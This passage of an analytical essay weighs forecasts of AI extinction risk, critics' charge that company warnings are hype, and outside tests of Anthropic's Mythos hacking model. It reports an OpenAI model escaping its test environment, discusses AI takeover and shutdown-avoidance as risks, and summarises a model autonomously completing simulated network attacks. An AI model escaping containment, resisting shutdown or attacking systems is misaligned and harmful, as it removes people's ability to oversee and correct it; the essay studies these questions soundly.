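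The experts and superforecasters may still have sorted themselves by their views on AI risk. A talented forecaster who concludes that AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason to stop forecasting elections and work on AI safety, and a study would then count her as an expert. The experts were also not a random group, since 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

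Skilled forecasters don't always give low estimates either. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record in public contests, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe, according to a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. A takeover need not kill everyone, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.38% estimate for extinction, but the difference in definitions alone can't easily explain such a large gap.

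Reciprocal scoring doesn't settle whether insiders know more, because it rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts, which doesn't show that those forecasts are right. The superforecasters scored better than the experts, and in both groups those who scored well gave lower estimates of risk. But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters scored better because they were good at predicting one another. They are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

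The superforecasters generally have less at stake than people who have built careers on the danger of AI, which is a reason to trust their motives. That doesn't show whether they understood AI well enough, but events have provided part of the answer.

### How the forecasts have fared

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. AI had improved faster than both the superforecasters and the experts expected, and the superforecasters had underestimated its progress more. They had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts had given it 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*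 (2025).

This counts in the specialists' favor, but less than four separate successes would, because the same improvement in language models was behind all four results. On climate technology, the experts' higher expectations made them less accurate. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in the technologies they study, and AI happened to progress fast. Over all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

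Most newer forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. Todd, a writer on AI who had been more bullish than most, predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

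The leaders' good results are what we would expect if private evidence helps, since they know what their companies are about to release and decide much of it themselves. But a chief executive who always promises rapid progress, for whatever reason, will also look well informed whenever progress is rapid. We can't tell from eighteen such months whether the leaders had foresight or are habitually optimistic.

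Other comparisons of forecasts with results show less one-sided errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, although respondents underestimated AI's progress on a test of hacking by 20 percentage points. Some of the most alarmed forecasters overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over its own development and reaching superintelligence within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd agrees with most forecasters, who expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and it has not.

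### From faster progress to extinction

People close to AI have been better judges of its speed than superforecasters, so their predicted dates deserve more weight. That record supports the premise that developers will soon build systems more capable than people. It doesn't support the later steps in the argument for extinction, which are that people would lose control of those systems and fail to recover.

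The tournament gives some idea of how much that premise matters by itself. After it ended, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070, which the superforecasters had given only a 13% chance. AGI here means AI that can cheaply substitute for human labour or have an equally large effect on the economy.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
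|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

(The top row differs from the earlier table because it covers only those who answered the later survey.) When the superforecasters conceded the point about AGI, their estimate more than quadrupled, but it was still only a sixth of the experts'. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if the superforecasters were badly wrong about timing. The gap shrinks more when both groups forecast to 2200, which suggests that they disagreed partly because the superforecasters expected any disaster to take longer.

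Someone who trusts the insiders can fairly reply that the speed of AI progress also affects whether people can control it. AGI "by 2070" left almost half a century for safety research and regulation, and a superforecaster who counted on that time should worry more if AGI arrives in 2030. In Field and colleagues' interviews, 17 of the 25 researchers feared that AI would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Having less time to prepare is a good reason for superforecasters to raise their estimates by more than the table implies. How much more depends on how hard AI is to control, which the scored forecasts don't measure.

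The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 scored questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Most of those questions were not about AI, so this doesn't prove that skill at forecasting AI is irrelevant. But individual forecasters, including experts, also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. If such a formula predicts as well as an expert does, predicting well is weak evidence of insight into what a superintelligent system would do.

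Waiting won't quickly show which side is right either. Suppose one person puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the ten years, the listener's confidence in the second person should rise only from 50% to about 53%, because the first gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.9%.

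Evidence about control can arrive much sooner. The escape of OpenAI's internal model in July 2026 is closer than any benchmark score to the evidence that sceptics said in 2023 would change their views, but their question required a finding by an independent evaluator, not a single escape. Insiders are best placed to know about such failures and how often safeguards prevent them, but they have no comparable advantage in judging whether an escaped system could kill everyone, a question that Marcus argued lies beyond technical expertise.

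## Company warnings and the charge of hype

Most of the critics who called the September 2026 warnings hype objected to what such warnings do for the industry, whatever the speaker believes, and did not accuse anyone of lying. Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) and Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) both accepted that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith. This charge is harder to refute than an accusation of fraud, but less relevant to whether the warnings are true.

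### The critics' case

Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued in 2023 that talk of extinction drew regulators away from harms to which AI was already contributing. Their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft and discrimination in housing and health care. As an example, they cited a meeting that summer at which AI executives made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden. They called the commitments "toothless" and complained that these hinted at a theoretical apocalypse instead of emphasising real risks.

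Hanna and Bender also attacked the evidence for extinction risk. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could solve problems that were not in its training data, but it would not describe the data, so nobody outside the company could check. People worried about extinction cited research of this kind, which Hanna and Bender called "junk science".

In *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract from their book *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna trace AI hype to the 1950s, when the field's founders made huge, poorly supported claims to seek Cold War military funding. Today's companies mainly court investors, who by the second quarter of 2024 were putting nearly half of their venture capital into AI. In 2026 Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings fit a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting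 with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

The complaint about secrecy was fair, because a company that withholds its data can't expect outsiders to take its word. But Hanna and Bender also denied that language models could reason at all, comparing them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that answers any question with a stock phrase. That denial is very hard to defend now that models solve research-level mathematics. If a claim that a model is powerful turns out to be true, repeating it in a warning isn't hype, so the charge of "unsubstantiated" has to be checked claim by claim.

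Critics use the term "criti-hype" for warnings that help the companies they criticise. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined it to describe "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", as Jacobin quotes him. Someone who says that AI will soon outthink humanity, and that this will be a disaster, accepts the companies' claim about how powerful AI will be and disputes only their claim that it will be good for people.

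Seymour thinks that the extinction argument also rests on a confusion. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers may say that it "wants" something because this helps them predict what it will do, but in his view people who make the extinction argument then treat the supposed want as a real cause that can produce further wants, such as self-preservation. He is right that this second step needs evidence. But a system that reliably acts as if it were avoiding shutdown would be just as hard to shut down whether or not it has an inner life, and researchers can test for that behaviour without settling what a goal is.

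Ball's criticism bears more directly on what insiders know. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment that summer. Ball remarked that he could have made up the same story with no inside knowledge. He also cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who noted that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Headlines about a model "gone rogue" therefore shifted the blame from the company to its product. This is a good point about responsibility, but it offers little reassurance, because Coxon's complaint was that the companies are careless with dangerous systems, and OpenAI's mistake is an example of that.

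### Four different charges

"Hype" covers at least four charges, and evidence for one may do nothing for the others.

The most familiar charge is that the warnings serve as advertising. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that a technology able to end civilisation can surely handle your work emails. He adds that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, whether or not anyone intends it. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise says that such stories impress potential investors. Showing that the warnings have this effect would require evidence that investors or customers who hear about extinction pay more than similar people who don't. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, calls the warnings "essentially free publicity" and asserts that venture capitalists "toss in billions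 more" every time doomers raise the alarm, but he gives no figures that would separate the effect of the warnings from that of the technology. Serazio observes that hundreds of billions of dollars followed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in AI development. But ChatGPT had come out four months before that letter, and the products themselves are an obvious reason to invest.

The effect could even run the other way. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the warnings "doom trolling" and urges the labs to behave like normal consumer companies, which explain what their products are good for and promise not to cause existential damage. If he is right about how normal companies sell things, threatening the customer's life is an odd way to do it. (It may work better on investors than on customers.)

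The second charge is that the warnings distract from present harms. Bender told the BBC that the companies' message was "look over here", away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert whom Ball cites, says that talk of existential threats may create a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it. This charge needs evidence that people or governments would do more about present harms if they heard less about extinction. Hanna and Bender cite the White House commitments but don't show that Biden would otherwise have obtained stricter promises about discrimination or wage theft. The worries AI researchers named to the UCL team suggest that the researchers, at least, have not been distracted. Regulators might be easier to distract, but finding out would take a separate study.

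The charge of regulatory capture is that established firms frighten governments into writing rules that keep competitors out. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this charge against the legislation Amodei proposed in November 2026. Good evidence for it would be rules that burden the proposer's rivals more than the proposer, or lobbyists who privately resist what their chief executive requests in public. Amodei's plan offers evidence for and against the charge. Mandatory risk assessments and outside testing are easier for rich companies to afford. But he also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would slow the leading companies first.

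The final charge is that predicting doom brings people status and money. It also applies to people who have never worked for a lab. Marcus thinks that doomers have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars, and the notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, refer to "AI safety" grifters. The size of the funding proves little, since people who sincerely fear a catastrophe would also raise money to prevent it. The charge would be stronger if researchers' estimates rose after they took jobs that depended on fear, or if researchers who grew calmer lost their grants. People who are calm about AI can make money too. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, says he isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

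### Did the fear come before the money?

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls the advertising, distraction and capture stories all clearly false. He first points to people with no company to promote. Most of the AI researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, who were largely academics, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Bengio turned to activism in 2023 without having worked for a major AI company. Hinton is a less clear example because he worked at Google until that year, when he left to speak more freely.

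Academics' answers show that fear of AI is common outside the labs, and commercial staff were relatively calm in Severin Field's small survey. Both findings are a serious problem for the claim that companies invented the fear to sell AI. But academics can absorb an idea that companies spread, so their answers don't show where the fear came from.

Alexander's evidence about dates addresses the charge of hype. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a discussion, recorded in 62 pages, of how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. Another participant was Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. OpenAI did not exist yet, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. By 2017 he worked at OpenAI, and he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety and hoped they could cooperate instead.

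That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that the labs form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept returning to the question "So how do we raise more money?" So Amodei was promoting something like his present policy before he had a company of his own to protect, and at least one colleague apparently saw it as an obstacle to business. But Brockman was resisting coordination, not talk of danger, and such talk could still have helped with fundraising.

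Founders who were worried about AI risk before they founded their companies are a case of selection. Alexander's dates therefore weaken the hype explanation, but they also weaken the knowledge explanation, at least as an account of why these people first became afraid. Amodei may have had excellent reasons for his fear in 2013, but those reasons were available to anybody. What the founders saw later may have confirmed their fear.

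Nor does an early date show that the fear was commercially useless. Elon Musk, an early investor in OpenAI, used to say that climate change would not kill everyone but that AI could make humanity extinct. According to Jacobin, such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Seymour sees the same reasoning today: if conscientious people don't build the technology with proper constraints, worse people will. An argument of that kind makes the danger a reason to fund the company. A locksmith may be honestly afraid of burglars, and may have been afraid since childhood, and his warnings will still sell locks. (There may also be burglars.)

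The charge of hype is harder to apply to people who give up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Alexander thinks Coxon probably also gave up equity worth millions when he resigned. Kokotajlo did gain a platform by starting a nonprofit that warns about AI, but few people would risk $2 million for a platform to say things they didn't believe.

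These sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, which the critics have mostly conceded. They are much weaker evidence of accuracy, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs, and they are no evidence about the executives who stayed. Serazio noted in October that both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering stock market listings worth a trillion dollars, and Anthropic went public the following month. Someone who holds shares in such a company may lose nothing by warning the public, and may even profit.

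### A warning that outsiders could check

Unlike a p(doom), the warning that Anthropic issued on 7 April 2026 was one that outsiders could test. The company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said showed "a leap" in finding software weaknesses and working out how to exploit them. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* summarises reported results in which the model, working by itself, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access and up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could repair their software first.

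All this looked like criti-hype. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus guessed that the model was probably not as bad as the company said. He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", because Anthropic was boasting of a powerful model that others could not evaluate. Another friend told him that real concern could not be separated from marketing, so governments needed to oversee the companies. But Marcus credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint" for holding back something potentially dangerous.

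The UK AI Security Institute was able to test Claude Mythos Preview and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. Before April 2025, no model had completed any exercise at that level. The institute also gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

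The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system. The model failed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version completed the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts and the first simulation in six of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

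In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and split Anthropic's announcement into two claims, one about exploiting flaws and the other about finding them. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) largely supports the claim about exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good, but their evidence came partly from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly from tests too easy to show a difference between the models.

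The second claim held up less well. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record in May was 262% above the 2025 level, which looks like dramatic proof. But Project Glasswing had also brought a surge of spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software that AI tools had already scanned, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage here probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had publicised the original warning, was "50/50" on whether people had overstated the danger, as he wrote in Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

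| Part of the warning | What outsiders found |
|---|---|
| A leap in exploiting flaws | About seven months ahead of trend (Epoch AI); first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack (AI Security Institute) |
| A leap in finding flaws | Very capable, but the gain over earlier models is unclear (Epoch AI) |
| Danger to well-defended systems | Not tested in April (AI Security Institute) |

The warning was substantially right, and it was also good publicity for Anthropic. Anyone who dismissed it because the company stood to gain would have been wrong about the model's ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack, which mattered most for security. But the announcement did overstate how much better the model was at finding flaws.

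The episode should raise a listener's trust in such companies only a little, because a company that cared only about publicity would also want to announce a real breakthrough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in Anthropic's position a candid company would issue a warning this accurate 90% of the time, and a publicity-seeking company would do so 60% of the time. A listener who began by thinking the two kinds of company equally likely should now think there is a 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, chance that the company is candid.

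Very little of that trust extends to claims about extinction. The institute could test Anthropic's claim about an existing model by setting up a network, running the model ten times and counting the steps, but claims about extinction concern systems that nobody has built. The hacking tests do involve one of the skills that Irving thinks would suffice for a takeover. However, the institute's staff had told Mythos Preview to attack, so its success shows that it was able to, not that it would be inclined to. A company that exaggerates a model's hacking skill can also expect testers to catch it within months, but no test can show that a researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10% should have said 1%.
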